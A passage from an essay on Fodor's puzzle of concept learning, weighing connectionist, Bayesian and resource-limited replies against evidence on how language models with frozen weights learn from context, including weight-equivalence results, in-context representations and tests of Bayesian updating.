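They point out that Fodor's problem returns if the space never changes. Similarity can help learning only if there is some limit on which regions can be concepts. A common proposal is that a region must be convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. A learner with a fixed space could then acquire only the concepts that correspond to convex regions of that space, however many examples it saw. To learn something radically new, it has to change the dimensions of the space.

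Suppose all the As lie within 1 unit of the origin of a plane with dimensions *x* and *y*, and the Bs form a ring around them at a distance of 2 or more. The Bs don't form a convex region, and no straight line separates them from the As. Now add a dimension *z* = *x*² + *y*². Every A has a *z* of at most 1 and every B has a *z* of at least 4, so a flat boundary at *z* = 2 separates them. Clatterbuck and Gentry think words often prompt this kind of change. A child who hears people call both whales and cows "mammals" has to separate whales from similar-looking fish, and may gain a new dimension for doing so. Clatterbuck and Gentry describe an experiment by Gary Lupyan and colleagues in which adults learned to tell two kinds of alien apart faster and more accurately when the kinds had nonsense names.

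According to Clatterbuck and Gentry, the data generate the new dimension, so the learner doesn't have to represent it beforehand as a hypothesis. That seems right, but *z* is a function of *x* and *y*, and a learner able to square and add could already have defined it. They concede that there may be no mathematical difference between adding the dimension and drawing a circular boundary in the old space. The difference is that the learner will sort later examples by the new dimension and find different groupings natural. This explains well how learning changes what a learner will find easy to learn, but it doesn't show that learning increases what the learner could express given unlimited time.

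### A fixed architecture already allows every setting

A follower of Fodor can give a more general reply, using Rule and Piantadosi's point about training. A network's design fixes the possible settings of its weights, and therefore the functions it can compute, so the follower can call these settings a hypothesis space.

A very small network shows that the limit is real. The learner described earlier, who had the concepts GREEN and TRIANGULAR, could combine them in sixteen ways. A single unit can take two inputs, one that is 1 for green things and one that is 1 for triangular things, and turn on if their weighted sum exceeds a threshold. With suitable weights, it can compute fourteen of the sixteen combinations, including "green or triangular". No weights will make it compute "green or triangular but not both" or its negation, so no amount of training will help. If we add a hidden unit that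 turns on only for green triangles, the network can compute both. For the first, the output unit adds the two original inputs, subtracts twice the hidden unit's activation and turns on if the result exceeds ½.

Connectionists can accept the limit and deny that it supports Fodor's conclusion. He argued that a learner must already be able to think of things as green or triangular to learn what "dax" means. But a setting of the weights that training hasn't reached yet isn't a thought, and nothing in the network describes it. The training program computes which small changes to the current weights would reduce the error, without consulting a list of possible settings. The rejoinder therefore shows that the design limits what the network can learn, but not that the network already had the concept.

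*Rethinking innateness* (Elman and colleagues, 1996) helps separate these claims by distinguishing three things that could be innate. Innate representations, the strongest kind, would be connections whose strengths already encode knowledge. Innate architecture is how units connect within a region and how regions connect to one another. Innate timing controls when developmental events happen, and small changes in timing can have large effects. A newborn might have much of its architecture and timing built in but very little knowledge. In these terms, the rejoinder shows only that a network's architecture precedes its learning, which no connectionist denies.

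### Networks that grow

Some connectionists gave a bolder answer by dropping the fixed architecture. In *The neural basis of cognitive development*, Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) argued that brains build their hypothesis spaces as they learn. Neurons in a child's frontal cortex, for instance, grow mostly after age two, and their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, reach more than thirty times their length at birth. Quartz and Sejnowski thought that activity caused by the environment guides much of this kind of growth, so that experience helps determine what the child can later represent.

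Quartz and Sejnowski also gave a mathematical argument for growing networks. A small network may be unable to represent the right answer, while a large one can represent so many answers that it needs a vast number of examples to rule out the wrong ones. A growing network can start small and add units only where errors remain. They cite Eric Baum's proof that networks able to add units can learn efficiently anything that any algorithm can learn efficiently. Finding the right weights for a network with fixed connections, even one with three units, belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

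In *Generative connectionist networks and constructivist cognitive development*, Mareschal and Shultz (1996) used one such procedure, cascade-correlation, to model children's development. The network starts with no hidden units. When the error stops falling, the program adds a hidden unit whose activation tracks the remaining error, fixes that unit's incoming weights and continues training. They argued that such networks escape Fodor's critique.

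Whether they do depends on how broadly we state the critique. A network that gains a hidden unit can compute functions that it could not compute before under any setting of its weights, so what it can represent has increased. But the designer fixed the rule for adding units, and that rule determines which networks could grow from the original one. If we count everything those networks could represent as available from the start, growth adds nothing. No learner could then gain expressive power, and Carey's complaint about Rey's notion of possession applies again.

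Language models have made the mathematical argument partly outdated. Developers usually fix the number of weights before training, at billions or more, and the models still learn a vast range of things, though from an enormous number of examples, as Quartz and Sejnowski would have predicted. The argument also doesn't help explain adaptation after release, because a released model doesn't grow new units when it reads a manual. The nearest equivalent is that each new token adds activations the model can use when processing later tokens, until the context window is full, but the same weights compute all these activations.

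### What is left when the weights are frozen

*Rethinking innateness* treats the weights as the level at which a network stores its knowledge, so a model with frozen weights can't change at that level. A connectionist who holds that learning is a change in the connections must conclude that such a model doesn't learn from its context. But a connectionist who cares more about new representations can ask whether they form in the activations.

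Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, studied how the two processes relate in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one set of experiments, each task had 64 items that varied in two features, and the network was given category labels for 32 of them. A network that had been trained on many tasks with simple rules could categorize the other items in a new task with its weights frozen. A network without this earlier training could not use the examples in its context and had to learn each task through weight changes. Russin and colleagues conclude that slow learning in the weights creates a faster kind of learning in the activations, which is more flexible but less well retained. Fast learning can also hinder slow learning, because a network that solves a task from its context makes few errors, and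 training then changes its weights very little.

### Context as an equivalent change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that a context has mathematically the same effect on a transformer as a small change to its weights.

A transformer consists of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from the rest of the text into the list of numbers for the current token. A feedforward network then transforms that list, beginning by multiplying it by a table of weights, *W*. Write *A*(*x*) for the attention layer's output when the model sees only the token *x*, and *A*(*C*, *x*) for its output when the context *C* comes first. Dherin and colleagues looked for a change Δ*W* that would make the block without the context behave like the original block with it:

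(*W* + Δ*W*) *A*(*x*) = *W* *A*(*C*, *x*)

The smallest change that does this is

Δ*W* = *W* [*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)] *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖*A*(*x*)‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *A*(*x*). Multiplying a column by a row gives a table whose rows are all multiples of the same row. Mathematicians call such a table rank 1, and a rank 1 change is the simplest kind of change to a weight table.

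Suppose that *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), that *A*(*x*) = (1, 1), and that the context shifts the attention output to *A*(*C*, *x*) = (3, 1). With the context, the original weights give (1×3 + 2×1, 3×3 + 1×1) = (5, 10). To get the same result without the context, we multiply *W* by the shift, (2, 0), which gives (2, 6). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 1) and dividing by 1² + 1² = 2 gives a Δ*W* with the rows (1, 1) and (3, 3). The new weights, *W* + Δ*W*, have the rows (2, 3) and (6, 4), and applying them to (1, 1) gives (5, 10) again.

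The result requires *A*(*x*) to be nonzero, because the formula divides by its size. Real transformers also add each layer's input to its output, and for these the equivalence requires changing a second set of numbers, the biases, and making separate changes in every block. Most importantly, the change depends on the token *x*. In the example, the new weights give the same result as the old ones for a different token with *A*(*x*) = (1, −1). If the context matters for that token too, it needs its own Δ*W*. A context therefore corresponds to a series of changes, one for each token the model processes, rather than to a single retrained model.

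Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer trained to fit linear relationships, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. They also calculated a single fixed change that approximated the effect of a context on many tokens. In a one-block transformer, this change also worked on tokens they had not used to calculate it, and worked better the more tokens they had used. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the original result to every position in the text and to later blocks, and tested it on similar tasks. Neither team tested large language models.

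The equivalence between reading a context and changing the weights holds for any prompt and any weights, as Dherin and colleagues point out, including the random weights of an untrained network. An untrained network that reads a manual undergoes an "implicit" change of weights and still can't write a line of code. We therefore can't use the equivalence to tell whether a model has learned anything, or to argue that context can add a capability because retraining can. But it does undermine the opposing argument that context cannot add a capability simply because the weights stay fixed, since for any particular output, some change of weights would have had exactly the same effect.

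### The claim that transformers run gradient descent

Earlier, in 2022 and 2023, several groups made the stronger proposal that transformers internally carry out something like gradient descent when they read examples. Gradient descent is the standard training method, in which a program repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues gave the clearest case, using a simplified form of attention. Suppose the context contains two examples of a rule, 1 paired with 3 and 2 paired with 6, and the query is 4. If a learner predicts *y* = *wx* and starts from *w* = 0, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises *w* to 0.1 × (3×1 + 6×2) = 1.5, so the learner predicts 6 for the query. The right answer is 12, and more steps would bring the prediction closer. Simplified attention can reach the same prediction without computing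 *w*. It multiplies each example's answer by the product of that example's input and the query, then adds the results and scales them, which gives 0.1 × (3×1×4 + 6×2×4) = 6. Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on such problems learned to do much the same. Damai Dai and colleagues argued that GPT models also fine-tune themselves implicitly in this way, although their mathematics covered only simplified attention.

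Later work cast doubt on whether the theory extends to real language models. In 2024 Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi objected that it relied on hand-picked weights unlike those of real models, and on training designed to produce in-context learning. They also found that the order of the examples affected in-context learning and gradient descent differently. The same year, Gilad Deutch and colleagues showed that untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored about as well as trained ones on earlier studies' measures of similarity to gradient descent.

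Dherin and colleagues can also write their series of weight changes as a form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is just algebra. Any series of changes reduces some quantity if we can choose the quantity afterward. Their result on the straight-line tasks is more informative, because there the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning on the same examples. So some transformers do something close to gradient descent on simple numerical problems, but nobody has shown that a large model learns from a manual this way.

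### Representations that form in context

A better test for the connectionist is whether a model with frozen weights can form a new internal representation, as NETtalk did in training. In 2025 Core Francisco Park and colleagues reported that it can. They arranged unrelated common words on a hidden grid and gave a model a long sequence of words, made by moving at random from each word to a neighboring one. As the sequence went on, the model's internal activations for neighboring words became more alike, until the layout of the activations resembled the grid. The words' usual meanings could not have produced this layout, because the researchers had placed the words at random.

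Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, replicated this finding with four open-weight models and then tested whether the models could use the representations they had formed. They measured how close the activations for neighboring words were, relative to those for all pairs of words, and how well distances between activations matched distances on the grid. Both measures generally improved as the context grew.

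The models could continue the sequence when it appeared as the start of their own response. They did much worse when the same sequence appeared in a user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. The activations reflected the grid equally well in both cases. A model can also continue such a sequence by repeating a step it has already seen, so the models may not have used the grid even when they succeeded.

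Lepori and colleagues also set a harder task that required the grid. After the sequence, they gave the models up to ten examples of a rule, such as "replace each word with the one two places below it", without stating the rule, and then asked about a new word. On a four-by-four grid, the open-weight models answered correctly about 40% of the time. Words two places apart never appeared next to each other in the sequence, so this shows that the models used the grid, but only a little. When the researchers listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored over 75%, so difficulty with the rule explains only part of the failure. The words' activations also reflected the grid less well when the words reappeared in the examples of the rule. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert.

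They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Some of these did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt listed the coordinates. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Under Shea's second theory, NETtalk's hidden patterns represented vowels because the rest of the network relied on them. If nothing in a language model relies on the grid pattern, then under the same theory the pattern carries information about the grid, as wet pavement does about rain, but does not represent it. Reading a structure from a model's activations therefore does not show that the model can use it, which also matters for anyone who monitors models by their internal states.

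### The invented language again

A connectionist would say that the model's ability to use the unpublished manual came mostly from training, which built representations of loops, lists and conditions, along with the ability to adjust to unfamiliar text. Training did this without testing hypotheses in an inner language, so Fodor's argument gives no reason to think that the untrained network already had these concepts.

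Reading the manual changes the model's activations, which disappear when the manual leaves the window, so a connectionist should not describe it as a small amount of training. But those activations may include a new representation of the command `tarn`, which goes backward through a list and stops at the first negative number. If the model can use that representation to write programs, it has gained a capability for the session. The manual also has an advantage over the random sequences of words because it describes how the language works, much as the coordinates in the prompt gave each word's position.

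On this view, whether the model has acquired `tarn` is an experimental question. The model should be able to use the command in a program unlike the manual's examples, find a mistake in someone else's use of it, and work out what would happen if the list contained no negative numbers. Continuing the manual's own examples correctly would not be enough, and neither would a distinctive pattern for `tarn` in the model's activations. But if researchers disrupted that pattern and the model lost these abilities but could still use Python as well as before, they would have good evidence that it had formed a new representation and was using it.

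## The Bayesian reply: learning as a shift of belief

Connectionists answer Fodor by denying that learning is hypothesis testing. Bayesians generally accept that it is, but dispute what Fodor concludes from this. In their account, a learner gives each of many hypotheses a degree of belief and adjusts these degrees as evidence comes in. This fits a language model with fixed weights better than the connectionist account, because the degrees of belief can be stored either in connections or in activations that last for one session. But it also raises Fodor's difficulty most plainly, since a rule for shifting belief among hypotheses doesn't supply new ones.

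### How evidence moves belief

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, gives the example of a friend who has two bags of jellybeans. Bag A contains one black, one red and two yellow, and bag B contains two yellow. The friend takes a yellow jellybean from one of the bags. How likely is it that the bag was B?

If the friend likes both bags equally, each has a probability of 0.5 before the draw, which is its prior. Bag B gives a yellow jellybean every time and bag A half the time. These figures are the likelihoods, meaning the probability of the evidence if each hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total of these products for all the hypotheses. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*,

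P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*d* | *h*′) P(*h*′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis *h*′. For bag B this gives (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.67. If the friend puts the jellybean back and draws yellow twice more from the same bag, the probability of bag B rises to 0.89.

The probabilities always add up to one, so a learner can believe one hypothesis more only by believing others less. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and one that the learner never listed gets no belief. A Bayesian version of the learner who has only GREEN and TRIANGULAR would spread its belief over their sixteen combinations. If the daxes are the large shapes, and the learner allows for occasional mistakes in the labels, it will come to favor whichever of the sixteen fits the examples least badly, and further examples may only make it more confident of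 a wrong answer.

At the 2005 symposium, Fodor said that every account of concept learning needs data, a source of hypotheses, and a measure of how well the data support each hypothesis. Bayes' rule is an excellent measure, but it doesn't explain where the hypotheses come from. The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied, in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, that programs using Bayes nets (diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached) can infer a cause that nobody has observed. If two events keep occurring together and neither causes the other, such a program may postulate a hidden cause of both. Gopnik reported that children and adults do this too. Fodor could answer that the program's designers had already allowed for hidden causes, so the evidence only determines when the program uses one.

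### What a learner could consider and what it is considering

Perfors concedes that every learner starts with a complete hypothesis space, but she distinguishes two senses of "starts with". The latent hypothesis space contains everything the learner can represent, while the explicit hypothesis space contains only the hypotheses it is weighing. She compares the latent space to the documents that someone could type on an English typewriter with endless paper, which include *The Tempest* but no poem in Russian. People can read, edit or burn a page only once someone has typed it.

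For Perfors, learning includes adding hypotheses to the explicit space as well as choosing among those already there. She argues that nothing, including learning, could enlarge the latent space. Any rules for adding hypotheses to it would define a larger space that was fixed all along, as with networks that grow. The only alternative is for hypotheses to appear at random. She therefore calls Fodor's point "true but trivial".

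She also thinks that Fodor draws the wrong conclusion from it. A learner must represent a hypothesis explicitly to test it, but the test doesn't make it explicit. The learner has already built it from primitives at another level, as a typist makes a document by pressing keys that are not themselves documents. These primitives need not be concepts that people can think about or put into words, which would explain why people can't define most of their concepts. There are higher levels too, since an English typewriter is only one of many possible machines. A learner that could switch to a Cyrillic keyboard would produce documents that looked entirely new to anyone who knew only the English ones.

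This is close to Rey's distinction between possessed and manifest concepts. Perfors agrees with Rey that the possibilities exist from the start, but also agrees with Carey that this is of little interest.

Niyogi (2005), in *The Universal Theory Model of Concepts and the Dissolution of the Puzzle*, had made a similar proposal and illustrated it with an experiment. Ten adults dragged 29 blocks around a screen, where some blocks lit up when they touched others. The blocks came in four kinds that looked alike and obeyed three laws. Three invented verbs, "gorp", "pilk" and "seb", each described what happened under one of the laws. Seven of the ten adults never noticed the different kinds and took all three verbs to mean roughly that one block lights up another. Niyogi then gave these seven an easier task with only two kinds of block. When they repeated the original task, all seven sorted the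 blocks into kinds and chose the right verb far more often than chance.

The extra practice from the repeat may account for some of the improvement, but it is plausible that they could not tell the verbs apart until they had a theory of the blocks that offered more than one meaning. Niyogi concludes that Fodor and his opponents are counting different things. Learning adds no meanings if we count those available across all the theories a person could ever reach, but it adds some if we count only those available under the person's current theory. He thinks the wider count suits questions about the species, and the narrower one suits questions about an individual at a particular moment.

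Someone testing a language model is usually asking the second sort of question. The model's latent space includes every function it would compute for some possible context, which, as we have seen, reveals little. Perfors notes that once we ask whether a learner can find a hypothesis efficiently, it matters where the search begins, how it proceeds and how long it takes. For instance, a learner that can store a useful combination as a single unit may reach hypotheses it would otherwise never have had time to build.

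### Reaching a hypothesis by luck

Deigan (*Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, 2021) grants Fodor even more than Perfors does. He accepts for the sake of argument that people could learn concepts only by testing hypotheses, and that testing a hypothesis about magnetic things involves thinking of things as magnetic. Fodor infers that the learner was already able to think of things that way, and so already had the concept. Deigan rejects this inference because people sometimes do things that they lack the ability to do. A terrible golfer can hit a hole in one by luck. Someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 may draw number 58 without having the ability to draw that ball in particular.

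Chance may play a part in thinking because no learner can check every hypothesis in an enormous space. Statisticians sample hypotheses instead, and many cognitive scientists believe that people's minds do something similar. In one common method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, the learner holds a single hypothesis, changes a random part of it and compares the new version with the old. It keeps the new version if that is more probable given the data, and occasionally if it is less probable, to avoid getting stuck. Over many rounds, the learner spends most of its time on probable hypotheses without listing them all.

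Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum used such a method in a 2012 model of how children learn about magnets. The model generates theories by applying rules at random, and some of these rules introduce new categories. A child might, for example, divide objects into magnets, which attract each other, and everything else. The child then finds some objects that magnets attract but that don't attract each other. A random change to the theory adds a third category, magnetic things that aren't magnets. The new theory predicts the observations better, so the child keeps it. According to Deigan, the child first considered this category by luck and could not have thought of it at will. The child gained the ability, and therefore the concept, only once the evidence had made the theory the child's normal starting point.

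One objection is that a learner can't sample from a space without already representing everything in it. Ullman and colleagues came close to agreeing when they wrote that, in a sense, learning "cannot really involve the discovery of anything 'new'". Deigan thinks they conceded too much. The learner constructs each hypothesis when it is needed rather than drawing it from a stored set, just as a person can produce an English sentence without having represented every English sentence beforehand.

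Deigan is less convincing on what happens between the lucky guess and its confirmation. The child has to work out what the new theory predicts, which looks like thinking about magnetic things quite systematically. He compares the child to a bad golfer whose lucky shot stops a foot from the hole. The golfer can sink the putt but still lacks the ability to play the hole that well. But Deigan admits that some learners might be able to think a thought again after having it once, whether or not the evidence supports it. These learners would owe their new concept to luck rather than evidence, so Fodor would say they hadn't learned it.

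Deigan replies to the 2008 argument that the whole idea of concept learning is confused. The 1975 argument about expressive power still stands, because the child's rules could have generated the winning theory all along.

The idea carries over quite well to language models, which usually pick each token partly at random. A model that attempts a hard programming problem thousands of times may find a working construction by chance. If an interpreter confirms that it works and the model saves it in its notes, later attempts can start from it. We would hardly say the model can solve the problem if it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, but we might well say that the model together with its notes can.

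### In-context adaptation as inference over hidden tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied the Bayesian account to language models. Its argument starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it infers what kind of document the text comes from. In the same way, given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model can infer that the shared task is to give nationalities, and continue with "Polish".

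Xie and colleagues call the hidden source of a document's regularities a concept. We can call it a task, to avoid confusion with Fodor's concepts. The model's prediction is then

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | *t*, prompt) × P(*t* | prompt)

where the sum runs over all tasks *t*. In words, each task makes its own prediction, and the model adds these up after weighting each one by how probable the task is given the prompt. (Xie and colleagues write an integral instead of a sum, which allows tasks to vary continuously.) As examples accumulate, one task usually takes nearly all the weight, and the model behaves as though it had selected that task.

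Prompts differ from ordinary documents, however, because a real biography seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the method can work anyway, for training documents produced by a mixture of simple random processes called hidden Markov models. With enough examples, the predictions become as accurate as possible, provided that each example does more to distinguish the right task from other tasks than the unnatural jumps between examples do to obscure it. Small networks trained on artificial documents of this kind did adapt to examples in context. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. It also assumes, as Fodor would expect, that the prompt's task belongs to the family of tasks behind the training documents.

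Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, dropped some of these restrictions. Their result allows for imperfect training, a much wider class of mixtures, and a finite number of examples, whereas Xie and colleagues had to let that number grow without limit. Wies and colleagues proved that the number of examples required grows only moderately (as a polynomial) as the demand for accuracy and certainty increases. They conclude that in this setting the examples serve more to identify the task than to teach it.

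This conclusion depends largely on the assumptions that every task was part of the training mixture and that each has a prior above some fixed minimum. The proof therefore shows that a model could appear to learn by identifying old tasks, but not that real models do nothing else. Wies and colleagues also cite experiments in which random labels hardly reduced a model's accuracy, though researchers disagree about how far such results support task selection.

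The change can look sudden. Suppose a task has a prior of 0.0001 and its rivals share the remaining 0.9999. The task predicts each example with probability 0.9, while every rival predicts it with probability 0.5. Each example then multiplies the odds in favor of the task by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so after *n* examples they are 1.8ⁿ to 9,999. The task becomes more probable than all its rivals combined at the sixteenth example, when 1.8ⁿ first exceeds 9,999.

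| Examples seen | Probability of the task | Probability the learner gives to the next example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 51.4% |
| 15 | 40.3% | 66.1% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 71.9% |
| 20 | 92.7% | 87.1% |

A tester who stopped at ten examples would find the learner barely better than guessing and miss that it becomes competent by twenty, although the task was among its hypotheses from the beginning. A much lower prior makes surprisingly little difference. With a prior of one in a billion, the task becomes the leading hypothesis at the thirty-sixth example. But with a prior of zero it never does, because multiplying zero by 1.8 any number of times still gives zero.

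### Do real models follow Bayes' rule?

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) reports sudden changes of this sort in GPT-3.5. The researchers gave the model sequences of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. After a few flips, the model continued with a random-looking sequence, but after enough repetitions it switched sharply to copying the pattern. When they asked it whether a sequence was random, its answers changed just as abruptly. They suggest that the model acts on the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them, as the formula requires. But the table shows that averaging can also produce a steep rise, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for either explanation.

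The order of the examples provides a stricter test. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihoods, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. A Bayesian learner must therefore reach the same conclusion whatever order they come in.

Falck, Wang and Holmes tested a consequence of this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). Suppose a model sees 50 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. It then invents 25 more flips, adds them to its context and predicts again. The invented flips add no information about the coin, so a Bayesian learner's average prediction over many runs should stay the same, though its prediction may move up or down on any one run. If the average shifts, the model is treating its own output as new evidence, which Falck and colleagues call introspective hallucination.

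Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Most models passed with 25 invented flips, although GPT-4 often failed, and failures were more common with 100. Most models also failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a made-up medical task in words. GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given little data, and its uncertainty shrank too slowly as the data increased. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

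Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but ask how much these effects reduce accuracy. They measure prediction error in bits, where giving a fair coin flip a 50% chance counts as one bit of error. After 256 random zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B's error is only 0.020 bits higher than an ideal Bayesian learner's, and the larger 14B version's is 0.011 bits higher. With that much data, however, a learner that copied the observed frequencies would do about as well.

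Small samples distinguish Bayesian learning from frequency copying more clearly. After seeing one digit, a learner that copies frequencies gives every other digit zero probability. The Qwen models kept a substantial probability for unseen digits, as a Bayesian learner would. After four digits, their predictions were still clearly closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies.

Chlon and colleagues also traced the order effects to how transformers record each token's position. Small networks they trained without position information had no measurable order effects. Averaging Qwen2.5-7B's predictions over sixteen orderings of the examples hardly changed its accuracy on 1,200 multiple-choice questions (70.1%, against 69.9% for a typical single ordering).

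The two papers are compatible. A model can be close to Bayesian when it predicts the next item from real data and still drift when it reads a long stretch of its own output. Chlon and colleagues' scoring doesn't test for this drift, which is the more worrying fault in an agent that relies on its own notes.

Work from 2026 has mostly looked at the beliefs that models state, with mixed results. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the probabilities that GPT-4o and Claude reported after seeing evidence with those implied by their earlier answers. The reported and implied probabilities roughly matched, though with statistically significant deviations. In another of the paper's experiments, 75% of GPT-4o's final probabilities and 89% of Claude's were 95% or higher, which makes differences hard to detect.

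Order effects appear here as well. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes simulated trials in which models updated in a nearly Bayesian way by default. But when strong evidence came early and weak evidence followed, their probability of convicting fell sharply, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. This is a mistake because even weak evidence of guilt should raise the probability of guilt. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and the strong evidence is twenty times as probable if the defendant is guilty. The probability of guilt rises to 95%. Weak evidence that is 1.2 times as probable if the defendant is guilty should then raise it to 96%. A learner whose estimate falls instead is doing something more like averaging the strength of the evidence.

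*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' beliefs in games with hidden information roughly followed Bayes' rule at first, but followed it less closely as the interaction went on. This was true of both the beliefs the models stated and the researchers' measure of their internal beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) concludes that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context, but it also finds that models with suitable tools can already make complex updates.

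Asking a model to state a probability partly tests whether it can reason about probability, and a model could do that badly even if its predictions adapt to examples in a Bayesian way. The results on internal beliefs are harder to explain this way, and they are consistent with Falck and colleagues' finding that departures from Bayes' rule grow with length.

### Tasks that training did not include

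The most important test for Fodor's argument is whether a model can learn a task that a Bayesian would have given no chance. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) provides such a test, using small transformers trained on numerical prediction tasks, each with its own rule. It compares them with an ideal Bayesian learner whose only hypotheses were the training tasks, so every other task had a prior of zero.

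With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers closely matched this benchmark and, like it, could not solve new tasks. With enough training tasks, they solved new tasks much better than the benchmark did. The threshold was near 2,900 tasks in one set of runs, and beyond it the transformers learned much as they would have from an unlimited supply of tasks. The paper concludes that they could learn "fundamentally new tasks" in context only because they departed from the Bayesian ideal for their training data.

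A Bayesian can reply that the networks were following a different prior, one that covered every rule of the same general form. This is a reasonable description of what they did. The new tasks were not in the training set, but they all had that form and so belonged to the wider family the training set came from. But if we can choose the prior after seeing the results, almost any successful learner will count as Bayesian, and the account no longer predicts which tasks a model can learn.

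The experiment does show that we can't infer a model's hypothesis space from a list of its training tasks. The unpublished programming language was absent from the model's training, but the command `tarn` could still have a prior above zero. If training has led the model to assign some probability to languages that combine loops, lists and conditions in many ways, then those combinations include `tarn`, which goes backward through a list to the first negative number. We could roughly estimate its effective prior by counting how many examples the model needs to learn `tarn` without the manual. A large number might mean that the prior is low, or that the examples didn't distinguish `tarn` well from its rivals.

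The manual's one-line definition of `tarn` can replace many examples. It can move nearly all the probability to the right hypothesis, because the manual would be very unlikely to contain that line if `tarn` did anything else. The model must still apply the definition correctly throughout a long program, which takes memory and time that Bayes' rule does not include.

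## How a fixed system can come to do more within its limits

Fodor deliberately set aside limits of memory and time, which Rule and Piantadosi think was a mistake. They accept that a learner's rules and starting materials determine everything it could ever express, but argue that a learner with limited resources can still gain concepts it could not use before. Their argument moves from the expressive power of minds to the structure of concepts to what it means to have a concept. They wrote about people, but much of what they say also applies to a language model with fixed weights.

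### Nothing left to gain

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table of rules. He modeled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, once someone writes a description of the other machine on the tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, no step-by-step procedure can compute anything that these machines can't. Universal systems can be very simple. Some universal Turing machines have fewer than two dozen rules, and Rule 110, a system that repeatedly recolors a row of black and white squares, has eight.

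Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too, since people can learn universal systems, such as programming languages, and reason about how they behave. If the mind is a computation, then concepts are computations as well, and a universal mind with unlimited memory and time can already express all of them. Learning, surgery or a head injury therefore can't increase its expressive power, though a new primitive could increase that of a weaker system.

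This fits Fodor's 1975 conclusion that learning adds no expressive power. But he inferred from it that learners gain no new primitive concepts, and that doesn't follow if they lacked something other than expressive power.

Turing considered a similar puzzle in 1950. A machine's rules must describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so they can't change, which makes it hard to see how the machine could learn. He answered that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". In an ordinary computer, the processor's instructions stay the same while the programs in memory change, and those programs are rules too. A language model's weights are like the processor's instructions, and a manual or procedure in its context window is like a program in memory.

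### Concepts made of smaller computations

Fodor reasoned that most word-sized concepts have no definitions and must therefore be primitive. Rule and Piantadosi agree that the search for definitions has mostly failed, but point out that a thing can have parts of a different kind from itself. The letter "A" is not made of smaller letters, yet a computer stores it as a string of bits. DACHSHUND might likewise consist of computations too simple to count as concepts. They argue that a concept must have some structure, or the mind could not tell it from other concepts. Even if only a label distinguished DOG from CAT, the concept and its label would together form a structure with parts.

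This shows that we can describe any concept as having parts, but not that people use those parts to learn it. Rule and Piantadosi say it is an open empirical question which simple computations the mind uses. They also concede that this step does not answer Fodor's 2008 argument, because by then he had extended his claim to concepts that are obviously combinations.

### What a name adds under a limit

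The first step assumed unlimited memory and time, which no real system has. A learner can do more within such limits by chunking, which means treating a group of symbols as a single unit with its own name.

Suppose a learner has ten primitive symbols and can hold a row of at most five. The number of expressions it can form is

10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ = 111,110

The learner then names two useful groups of three primitives. It still holds at most five symbols, but it now has twelve to choose from:

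12 + 12² + 12³ + 12⁴ + 12⁵ = 271,452

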